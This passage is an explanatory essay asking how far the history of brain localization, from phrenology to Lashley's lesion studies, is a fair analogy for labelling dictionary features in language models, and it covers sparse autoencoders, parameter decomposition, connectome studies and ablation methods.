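# Where the Brain-Localization Analogy Fails for Dictionary Features in Neural Networks

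## Localizing functions in brains and finding features in language models

Brain localization is the attempt to assign mental functions, such as speech or memory, to particular parts of the brain. It became a research programme around 1800. Some of its early assignments are still in textbooks, but many others named the wrong place or a function that psychologists no longer believe exists. Since the early 2020s, researchers who study language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) have been doing something that seems similar. They break a model's internal numbers into thousands of components and name each one after what activates it. A component that is active on Arabic text, for example, becomes the Arabic-script feature. Critics warn that neurologists tried something similar and ran into problems. Others answer that artificial networks differ from brains in exactly the respects that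 caused those problems.

A localization claim holds that a particular part of a brain or network carries out a named mental function. Investigators must be able to identify the part, such as a fold of the cortex (the brain's outer layer). The function comes from a list that someone drew up, often before looking inside the brain or network. The claim also needs evidence tying the part to the function, such as a correlation across individuals or a loss of the function after damage to the part. A claim can fail because the investigator drew the part's borders badly, because the function isn't a real unit of mental life, or because the evidence doesn't support the link.

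### From Gall to Lashley

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a physician who began lecturing on the subject in Vienna in 1796, supplied all three elements. He thought the traditional faculties of perception, memory and judgment were too abstract, and replaced them with practical ones such as music, mathematics, wit and religiosity. In his view, people remembered a tune with the music faculty rather than with a general memory. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, count 27 faculties in his final list. He placed 26 of them in the cerebral cortex and one, the reproductive instinct, in the cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back of the head. Earlier versions of the list included a "vital force" and an organ for choosing food, both in the brainstem, and a Dutch anatomist who wrote up the doctrine in 1804 counted thirty faculties.

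Gall's main evidence was the shape of the skull, because he assumed that a well-developed organ pushes out the bone above it. *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to his schooldays, when he noticed that classmates with a good memory for words often had bulging eyes. He later collected skulls and casts of criminals, the insane and gifted musicians. He gathered much more evidence for the reproductive instinct, including comparisons of men with women, castrated animals with thin necks, patients with head injuries, and a young widow whose nape felt hot to his hand during her convulsions. Eling and Finger credit him with seeing the value of many converging kinds of evidence, but they think his faith in skull evidence led him to dismiss whatever contradicted it.

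Gall's list of faculties deserves as much attention as his evidence from skulls, though his story is usually told as a lesson about bad evidence. Philosophers now call such a list, the functions that a science assumes exist and looks for, a cognitive ontology. Gall started with the faculties and looked for their organs, so he could learn from a bump at most where a faculty was located, and could hardly learn that it did not exist.

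The French physiologist Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) studied brain function by ablation rather than by collecting skulls. He removed part of an animal's brain and observed what the animal could no longer do. When he cut away the cerebellum of birds layer by layer, they stumbled as if drunk but seemed otherwise normal, and he concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. When he removed tissue from the cerebral hemispheres, however, hens and pigeons lost perception, will and intelligence together, and the loss grew with the amount of tissue removed, wherever he removed it. After small ablations, these faculties also returned together. Flourens inferred that the hemispheres act as a single organ.

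That doctrine stood for about forty years. Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, gives two reasons for its success. The first is that Flourens's surgery was crude. He must have cut more than he intended, and infection and swelling then spread the damage to an unknown extent. Such imprecise damage can make separate functions look like one. The second is that the doctrine suited the philosophy of the day, which took the mind to be one indivisible substance, so physiologists ignored earlier evidence that each hemisphere controls the opposite side of the body.

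Gall's objections to Flourens have held up better than his own theory. He doubted that anyone could remove one part of a brain without affecting its neighbours. He also argued that even if an animal loses a function after losing a part, this does not show that the part alone was responsible. These objections were sound, although Gall was wrong about the cerebellum and Flourens, as Eling and Finger note, turned out to be right.

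Localization returned in 1861, when the Paris surgeon Paul Broca described a patient named Leborgne in *Remarks on the Seat of the Faculty of Articulated Language*. For about twenty years, Leborgne had said little except the syllable "tan" and a few oaths, though his intelligence seemed intact. When he died, Broca found damage in the third frontal convolution of the left hemisphere, a fold of the frontal lobe that now carries Broca's name, and inferred that this was the seat of articulate speech. This function was much narrower than "language". Broca held that such patients lack only "the faculty of articulating words" and still hear and understand, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical history that quotes him.

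Broca had weak evidence, consisting of one brain, which he did not dissect, and a few months later that of a second patient, Lelong. Tizard reports that the neurologist Pierre Marie later found further damage in one brain, extending to another area involved in language, and general wasting in the other. Still, *Broca's aphasiacs*, a historical review, notes that modern imaging of both brains has partly vindicated Broca. The case has come to represent the success of localization, and it is a fair example of a claim that lasted despite the poor evidence first offered for it.

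The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson accepted most of Broca's facts but rejected the inference. In *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), he agreed that damage to one half of the brain, usually the left, can make a person speechless, and that the third frontal convolution was the part most often damaged. But he wrote that locating the damage that destroys speech and locating speech "are two different things". Damage to a part can stop a function that the part doesn't perform, as when a blown fuse silences a radio.

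Hughlings Jackson observed that a patient who could not say "gold is yellow", aloud or to himself, could still understand the sentence when somebody else said it, and might even swear when vexed. Some processes for words had therefore survived, presumably in the undamaged half of the brain. Jackson concluded that the patient had lost "propositionizing", the voluntary putting together of words into a statement, but kept the automatic use of words. The lesion alone did not show which function was lost. Jackson had to infer that from everything the patient could still do, and his answer changed the name of the function to be located.

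Few heeded the warning. From 1870 physiologists mapped the cortex using electric currents and ablations, and many of the locations they assigned to functions were wrong. David Ferrier, one of the best of them, placed vision in the angular gyrus, some way from the visual cortex at the back of the brain. Tizard suspects that Ferrier had unknowingly cut the fibres leading to the visual cortex.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tested localization quantitatively. He trained rats to run a maze, removed some of their cortex, tested them again, and examined their brains after death to measure how much was gone. In the study of fifty rats that Tizard describes, the impairment was roughly proportional to the amount of cortex removed and did not depend on which part was removed. Lashley drew two principles from this. *Equipotentiality* means that, for a task like the maze, any region of the cortex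 can serve as well as any other. *Mass action* means that the more cortex an animal has left, the better it learns. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he went further and denied that units of structure correspond to units of function at all. He did allow exceptions, such as the ability to tell light from dark, which suffered only when he damaged the visual cortex.

Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov both proposed a rival explanation. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. If each sense has its own patch of cortex, a small lesion removes some cues and leaves the rat to rely on the rest, while a large lesion removes more. The impairment will therefore grow with the size of the lesion even though every function has a definite place. Lashley had run controls for this and found that rats learned the maze just as well after he removed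 their eyes or cut the nerve paths that carry the sense of movement. Other experimenters got results that supported the rival explanation. One removed about a tenth of the cortex, all within the visual area, and the rats learned mazes in the dark as well as normal animals did. Tizard concluded that the evidence conflicted and that more than one hypothesis could account for Lashley's findings.

People usually cite Lashley to show that functions can be spread across the brain. But the exchange with Hunter and Pavlov suggests that a task with several solutions will look spread out even if its components are localized. Lashley himself came to distrust easy readings of such data. *The Influence of "Background Theories"* (Liggieri, 2026), a study of his unpublished notes, shows that late in his career he argued that prior theories shape which experiments people run and what they accept as evidence.

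Tizard summarizes her contemporaries' reasoning as a single argument. A lesion at X produces a symptom, the symptom shows that a psychological trait is damaged, and so the trait must be located at X. This argument works only if the mind divides into discrete traits and the brain into independent centres, and those who used it seldom stated either assumption.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

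In a language model, the obvious candidate for a "part" is the artificial neuron. A language model is a network that predicts the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it transforms its input. They start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them after each prediction to make the correct token slightly more likely. They stay fixed once training is over. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with every token. A neuron is a single hidden unit of the network, and a layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each token.

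Many neurons in neural networks respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot explain a network by giving each neuron a single label. They call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

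One possible explanation is that the network's meaningful units are fixed mixtures of neurons. A layer's 512 activations are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a mixture of neurons is a direction that doesn't line up with any axis. There may also be more meaningful directions than neurons, a condition known as *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any extra directions must overlap with others, and reading the value along one direction also picks up some of the values along those it overlaps.

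A small example shows how a network might represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are points in a plane, and it represents three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, which is too low. The scheme therefore works well when features seldom occur together, and in text most topics are absent most of the time. Each neuron takes part in at least two of the three features, so anyone who studies the neurons one at a time will find them polysemantic.

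Neurons can also come to respond to unrelated things for a reason other than crowding. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated kinds of input because its loss is lower. The team had tried to build language models whose neurons each responded to one thing, and gave up on the approach for this reason.

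### The sparse autoencoder

The alternative is to leave the language model as it is and learn a better set of parts afterwards. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few entries of a large learned list. In symbols:

x ≈ Wz + b

Here x is the vector of activations for one token, with 512 entries in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. The vector z has 4,096 entries in the dictionary they examined most closely, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token. W is a table with 512 rows and 4,096 columns, and each column is a direction in activation space, with length 1. The vector b is a constant offset. The equation starts with this offset and adds the few directions whose entries in z are not zero, each multiplied by its entry.

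The SAE's encoder computes z from x as z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), where Wₑ and bₑ are also learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A *dictionary feature*, or feature for short, is one column of W together with the encoder's rule for how strongly that column is active on an input.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large set of activation vectors (8 billion of them in this case):

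loss = ‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The squared term measures *reconstruction error*, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The other term penalizes the total size of z, which pushes most entries to zero. Without it, 4,096 directions could rebuild 512 numbers in infinitely many ways, with no reason to prefer any of them. The columns of W must keep length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the entries of z smaller, without setting more entries to zero. A higher λ puts more weight on the penalty, which gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

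Neither term in the training objective measures what a feature means or what the language model goes on to predict. Features therefore come out of training without names. A feature's effect on the model's predictions can also serve as an independent check, since training did not optimize for it.

The fit was decent but far from complete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. Of the 4,096 features, 168 were never active across 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team set both groups aside.

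### How a feature gets its label

Feature 3450 from that dictionary illustrates the rest of the process. At the end of training it had only a direction, an encoder rule and a number. The researchers read samples of text that activated it, from the weakest activations to the strongest, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing if one reads just their strongest examples. The text was in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script, so the researchers hypothesized that the feature represents Arabic script.

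"Towards Monosemanticity" tested whether a feature responded specifically to Arabic script, using a measure of the script that did not depend on the feature. It scored each piece of text by how much more probable the text is among Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole, which is easy to estimate because the script has its own range of character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, a share about 600 times as large. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active.

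Feature 3450 was also inactive on some Arabic text. On the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, a different feature was active. When an Arabic character took up two tokens in the model's input, feature 3450 was typically active only on the last token, and a third feature was active on the first. A precise label would have to include these exceptions. Larger dictionaries often divide the same kind of text among even more features, which researchers call *feature splitting*.

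The evidence up to this point was correlational, like Gall's, though much better. Bricken and colleagues then intervened by ablating the feature. They subtracted its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the layer's activations, and ran the rest of the model. In the examples they display, predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. Conversely, when they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which would naturally be followed by more numbers, and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model generated text that matched the feature's label.

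Finally, they checked that the SAE feature was not just a copy of a single neuron. The feature's direction had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic script was only a small part, so someone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

Bricken and colleagues said they chose this example because it is easy to check. Most features have no such external measure. Character codes can't identify text about fantasy games, for example. People also can't read samples for thousands of features, so the team used Anthropic's model Claude for much of the labelling. For each feature, they gave Claude 49 short samples with the feature's activations marked, along with some of the tokens the feature made more or less likely, and Claude wrote a brief explanation.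 In a fresh conversation, Claude received only the explanation and predicted the feature's activations on sixty other samples. The team rated an explanation by how closely these predictions matched the actual activations. Claude also used the explanation alone to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. One team member also scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis.

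Some labels have less evidence behind them than the Arabic one. Shi and colleagues distinguish between testing how well a description predicts when a feature is active and testing how an edit along the feature's direction changes the output. They point out that a feature can pass the first test even if the network doesn't use it.

### A label as an address

Labelling a feature in a language model resembles assigning a mental faculty to a place in the brain. Gall put wit near the top of the forehead, and researchers at Anthropic put Arabic script at direction 3450. Both gave a part a name from human vocabulary and offered evidence for the link. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that interpretability and cognitive neuroscience share problems as well as methods. They find that many studies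 of networks locate a component that affects some behaviour and offer this as an explanation, without describing what the component does. Hughlings Jackson made a similar objection to localizing functions in the brain.

Those who think the analogy fails point to three differences. First, researchers can read every weight of a network and every activation on any input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. Second, Flourens could not remove part of a hemisphere without bruising the rest, and he could not put it back, whereas a researcher can delete exactly one feature on one token, restore it, and easily repeat the test on a million other inputs. The third difference concerns the parts themselves rather than the evidence about them. Broca had to work with the brain's anatomical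 folds, which might not match its functions, whereas training selects the directions that serve as dictionary features because a few of them at a time are enough to reconstruct what the network computed.

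## Complete access to weights and activations

The argument from access has two premises: brain localization went wrong because its data were scarce, noisy and indirect, and researchers can read an artificial network completely, as often as they like. If both are true, researchers who label the features of a language model need not repeat the errors of brain localization.

History only partly supports the premise about data. Better data would have helped Gall, Broca and Ferrier, but Gall did not get his list of faculties from bad data. With a recording of every cell in a witty person's brain, he could still have declared the cells that were more active during jokes to be the organ of wit. Hughlings Jackson objected that locating the damage that destroys speech does not locate speech, and his objection holds however precisely one maps the damage. When two researchers applied the methods of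 neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, complete recordings were not enough for them to work out how the chip processes information. At most, then, complete access removes the errors that came from poor data, though that would still be very valuable.

### Olah's list

Chris Olah, later a co-author of "Towards Monosemanticity", explained in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) why his job is so much easier than a neuroscientist's, drawing his examples mainly from image networks. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, often millions of images. The recordings have no noise, the neurons don't tire, and he can return to them later and find them unchanged. He also has the weights. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping *connectomes*, diagrams of which neurons connect to which, but even a finished connectome does not give the strength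 of a connection or whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's weights give both. In principle, one can read the network's algorithm directly from them, though Olah admits that this is tricky.

Olah also has fewer neurons to study. Many image networks apply the same detector at every position in the picture, so thousands of neurons share one set of weights. He estimates that the early visual stages of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. To learn what a neuron detects, he can start from random noise and adjust the picture until the neuron responds strongly, a technique called *feature visualization*. If a whole dog's head emerges, and not just an ear, the neuron responds to whole heads, because every adjustment was made to raise its activation. He can also delete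 neurons or edit single weights without harming an animal. Everyone can study the same network, too. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on that, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

Two of these advantages are smaller in language models. Feature visualization is much harder because text consists of separate tokens, which cannot be adjusted gradually as a pixel's colour can. Although a language model applies the same weights at every token, even a small one with four layers of 3,072 neurons each has 12,288 neurons to study.

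The other advantages carry over and remove several old problems. There is no recording noise, and researchers don't need a proxy such as the skull shapes Gall studied or the blood oxygen that functional MRI detects, which changes seconds after the neural activity. Cases are no longer scarce, because researchers can run a model on as many texts as they have. They can also examine a network without changing it, while Lashley could examine a rat's lesion only after the rat was dead. Differences between individuals don't matter if a claim is about one particular model, but a claim about language models in general still requires comparing several. Outsiders also can't inspect a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

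Olah recommends exploiting these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". He does not claim that they make anyone immune to repeating past mistakes, and that stronger claim would be harder to defend.

### From activations to features

Researchers can read all of a model's activations, but the labels they assign are for features, and a language model doesn't store feature values anywhere. The activation of feature 3450 on an Arabic token, for example, came from the SAE's encoder, and an SAE trained with a different dictionary size or sparsity penalty would have produced a different list of features from the same activations. A coloured patch on a brain scan also comes from a statistical model with adjustable settings, but the activations going into the SAE, unlike brain-scan data, have no measurement error.

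An SAE can reconstruct activations poorly even when the data are perfect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features. The model then predicted about as poorly as it had after a tenth of its training. The researchers had complete access to the layer, so the loss came entirely from the step between activations and features.

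The training loss of a standard SAE also doesn't include the weights of the model it describes. Imagine two language models that compute identical activations up to some layer but have different weights after it, so that one uses a certain direction to choose the next word and the other discards it. An SAE trained on that layer would be the same for both. The ablations by Bricken and colleagues involved the later weights, but only after training had fixed the features. Access to the weights, which sounds like the most powerful advantage on Olah's list, therefore doesn't help in learning a standard dictionary.

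### Bringing the weights in

One remedy is the *transcoder*. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input rather than reconstruct one set of activations. It therefore imitates a computation that the weights perform. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the input of one MLP layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and later ones.

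After replacing the MLP layers with transcoders, researchers can draw an *attribution graph* for a given text. The nodes are the active features, and each arrow has a number showing how strongly an earlier feature influenced a later one. Bushnaq and colleagues, who draw similar graphs with different nodes, acknowledge that the model's output can't be computed from the graph alone, because the arrows show the amount of influence but not the rule that turns one value into the next. The amounts can also be wrong if researchers estimate them by measuring the effect of a tiny change. For example, an attention head, the unit that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, may already give nearly all its attention to one token. A tiny change to an upstream feature will then hardly affect the head, even if removing that feature would completely redirect its attention.

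A transcoder also usually has far more units than the layer it replaces, so it can produce the right outputs in ways that the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues regard feature splitting as one example.

*Parameter decomposition* avoids the substitution by dividing up the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that researchers should look for a network's mechanisms in its weights because training stores them there. They split all of the network's weights together into components that must sum to the original weights. Each input should require as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. For example, if a network has learned that the sky is blue, that knowledge may involve neurons in several layers, yet a single component could hold it. Deleting that component should change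 nothing on inputs that don't require the fact.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including one that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, but the researchers could not yet use it on anything larger. Each component could take as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended on careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost with much smaller components. Bushnaq and colleagues developed this version further and applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum:

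W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a *subcomponent*. Given an input x, it computes the number v·x and adds v·x times the direction u to the output. For each token, a second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. Training tests these estimates by weakening or deleting the subcomponents rated unnecessary, sometimes in random combinations and sometimes in the combination an optimizer finds most damaging, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions.

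This test discourages feature splitting. If a parameter decomposition split one broad component into ten narrow copies, and any given text needed only one, the test could turn the other nine back on in any combination. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents available, and it used 6,500 to 7,000 of them in each case. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

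The description is still lossy. The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and a token required 205 of them on average. The model predicted almost as well as the original with every subcomponent switched on, but with only the necessary ones it predicted about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. That is close to the figure for GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because the models are so different and the researchers here replaced nearly the whole model instead of one layer.

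A researcher who has every weight in a network still has to decide how to divide them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared weights to a compiled computer program, whose binary file is complete but still has to be reverse engineered. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make the difficulty more precise in *Weights Read and Write Features* by pointing out that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions.

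Activations can show how to divide a weight matrix into parts when the weights alone do not. For example, the matrix that doubles every vector in a plane is the sum of one part that doubles the horizontal component and another that doubles the vertical component. It is also the sum of two parts that each double the component along one diagonal. Nothing in the matrix favors either division. But if every input lies along one of the diagonals, the diagonal division needs only one part per input, while the horizontal-vertical division needs two. Cao and colleagues therefore train a dictionary of activation features and a set of weight components together, so that each component is switched on by a feature whose meaning researchers can examine.

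Parameter decomposition uses information that SAEs discard, but its units, like an SAE's features, are produced by a second round of training.

### Inputs that nobody has run

Researchers have complete activations only for the inputs they have run. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and can take 512 of them at once, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ different full-length inputs. Any set of recordings covers a tiny sample of these, and a feature's label can change with the sample.

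A sample can even support an entirely wrong explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an imaginary decomposition with one component for every text in the training data. Each component produces exactly the model's output on its own text and is inactive on all others. Although this decomposition looks ideal because it reproduces every recorded output with one component at a time, it is just a table of answers that could be compiled without looking inside the model, and it would be useless on a new text. The researchers require their components to survive deletion in any combination partly to rule out cases like this.

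The same weights produce a model's output on every possible text, so they don't depend on which texts are sampled, and this is a good reason to study them. However, the methods that divide the weights into components do depend on a sample, because they look for components that are each needed for only a few of the sampled texts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) deliberately uses this dependence to save computation, recovering only the mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of texts. If a model responds in a special way to a rare phrase that the sample doesn't contain, the weights responsible can still be read, but nothing in the sample would lead a method to separate them from the rest.

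### The wiring of a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides a partial test of how much a wiring diagram can reveal. It has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of the connections between them in 1986. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a 2025 news report, many scientists hailed the map as a blueprint for how signals flow in the worm's brain. Like other connectomes, it did not include the strength or sign of the connections.

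Decades later, Randi, Sharma and colleagues directly measured the signals between neurons in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every thirty seconds and watched the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and 6% of them passed a strict test for a reliable response.

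The team then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. They used the number of contacts between two neurons as the strength of their connection and guessed its sign from gene expression. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs the predicted sizes fitted so badly that R², which equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero. Guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The team next adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

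This is partly because neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. When the researchers stimulated a neuron called RID, which has few, weak outgoing connections, three types of neuron responded even though the wiring suggested they shouldn't. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, the responses shrank or vanished. The wiring diagram also predicted signals somewhat better in the mutants than in ordinary worms, though still not well.

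Newer work from the same laboratory is more favorable to the wiring diagram. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer and colleagues fitted a different model to the stimulation data, allowing connections only where the worm has them. On held-out worms, it predicted responses 92% as well as the reproducibility of the measurements would allow. Models with a shuffled wiring diagram did much worse, and adding connections did not help. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", while Creamer added that wireless signals may still be very important for particular pairs of neurons. The wiring is a strong constraint, but it became useful for prediction only after researchers had learned the connection strengths from recorded activity.

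A language model lacks the gaps that made the worm so hard to predict. Its weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and no signal travels outside them, so anyone can predict all of its activations exactly by running it. Interpretability research starts from there, and Creamer's model brings worm research to roughly the same point. Creamer's model predicts which neurons will respond, but nobody yet knows which pathways are responsible, a reservation that Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who took no part in the work, expressed to The Transmitter.

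In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), Sophie Dvali and colleagues grouped the worm's neurons once by their wiring and once by the signals that pass between them. The groups mostly did not match. The clearest exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a separate group both times. The best-connected neurons also mostly differed between the two networks. Assigning functions to clusters in the wiring diagram would therefore have put many borders between parts in places where the signalling network has none. Clusters of large weights in a language model could mislead researchers in the same way.

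Fruit flies provide a more encouraging case. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a simulation that combines the measured wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways with one further requirement, that the network perform a visual computation useful to the fly. The simulation correctly predicted the responses of many individual neurons to moving images. Its builders credit the connectome with much of this success, but they already knew that the circuit detects motion, whereas someone studying an unknown feature has no comparable knowledge of its function.

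### Errors that access exposes

Complete access makes errors easier to catch, though it does not prevent them. Defenders of the argument from access can make this more modest claim, which the evidence supports much better. Pierre Marie could re-examine the brains Broca had described, but he could no longer test the patients. A critic of a claim about an open model can repeat the original experiment on the same model and then run a new experiment.

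For example, researchers often report that a model has a "previous-token head", an attention head that mostly attends to the token just before the current one. This localizes the behaviour to one head, and by the usual test the four-layer model has such a head. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention weights, they traced much of the behaviour to a single pair of subcomponents that extends across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Labelling one head as the previous-token head had identified where the behaviour is strongest but missed the rest of the mechanism.

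About five months after Bushnaq and colleagues published their method, Cao and colleagues tested it on one weight matrix in each of three other models. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five passages, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With components found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, which are much larger. With components found by Cao and colleagues' own method, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. Cao and colleagues may not have used the rival method as well as its developers would, and decomposing a single matrix is a different task from decomposing a whole model. But both teams have released their code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

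A check of this kind needs an agreed standard as well as access, and sometimes there isn't one. To test their finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues again used an optimizer to find the most damaging deletions. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had changed moderately, and after 160 they were almost unrelated to the originals. The researchers do not know how many steps a sound decomposition should withstand. If they require too few, explanations that work for single texts may fail when combined, but if they require too many, the optimizer can exploit random interference between unused parts, and the test will then reject correct decompositions.

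## Cheap, exact interventions

Unlike Flourens and Lashley, who could not undo a lesion, a researcher can remove part of a language model, restore it and run the test again. According to the argument from intervention, this gives researchers far better evidence about function than any lesion could.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares three common versions. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on an unrelated text. *Activation patching* also swaps in output from another text, but one chosen more carefully, such as a false statement that differs from a true one in a single word. *Steering* adds or subtracts a feature's direction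 while the model is running, often at several strengths, to change the model's output.

Interventions on brains are much cruder. A stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. Surgeons aim better, but Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, destroyed more than 80% of their target, a small brain area, in only four of the eleven zebra finches they lesioned with an electric current. Drugs can silence an area temporarily but may diffuse into its neighbours. *Optogenetics*, which uses an added gene to make neurons respond to light, can switch them within milliseconds. Even so, *Connectomes*, a review of brain wiring maps, calls manipulating individual synapses at scale in living animals "aspirational". *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* also warns that any manipulation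 makes the brain reconfigure itself and settle into a new state, whereas a language model's weights stay the same however often someone ablates its parts.

To infer a part's function even from a precise intervention, a researcher must assume that the intervention changes only the intended quantity, that it leaves the network in a state it could normally reach, and that its effect reveals what the part does.

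### Two ways to remove a feature

A small example shows how an exact operation can still be ambiguous. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents feature a along the direction (1, 0) and feature b along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and they overlap, as many directions must in superposition. On some token, a is active at strength 2 and b at strength 3, so the layer's activations are x = 2a + 3b = (3.8, 2.4). If a later part of the network takes the dot product of x with b, it gets 4.2. Feature b contributes 3 of this, and the overlap with a contributes 1.2.

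A researcher can remove feature a by subtracting its contribution, 2a, from x. The researcher can also project a out of x, which deletes everything along a's direction, whatever its source.

| | Activations | Reading along a | Reading along b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.8, 2.4) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| After subtracting 2a | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| After projecting out a | (0, 2.4) | 0 | 1.92 |

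Subtraction leaves b at its true strength of 3, but a later component that reads along a still gets 1.8 from b. Projection brings that reading to zero but also removes about a third of b's strength. "We removed the feature" describes both experiments, but subtraction shows what the model would do if feature a had been inactive, while projection shows what it would do if nothing downstream could read anything along a.

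Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic-script feature by subtracting it, which relies on the dictionary for the feature's strength as well as its direction. If the encoder had output 1.5 instead of 2, subtraction would have left a quarter of the feature in place.

It can be just as hard to say what counts as a neutral value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, the value that removes the difference is 5, halfway between. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is five times as far from that midpoint as the false statement's activation, and on the same side. An ablation meant to delete the signal for "true" therefore adds a strong signal for "false".

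Ahmad and colleagues put all such replacements on one scale, which they call the dose:
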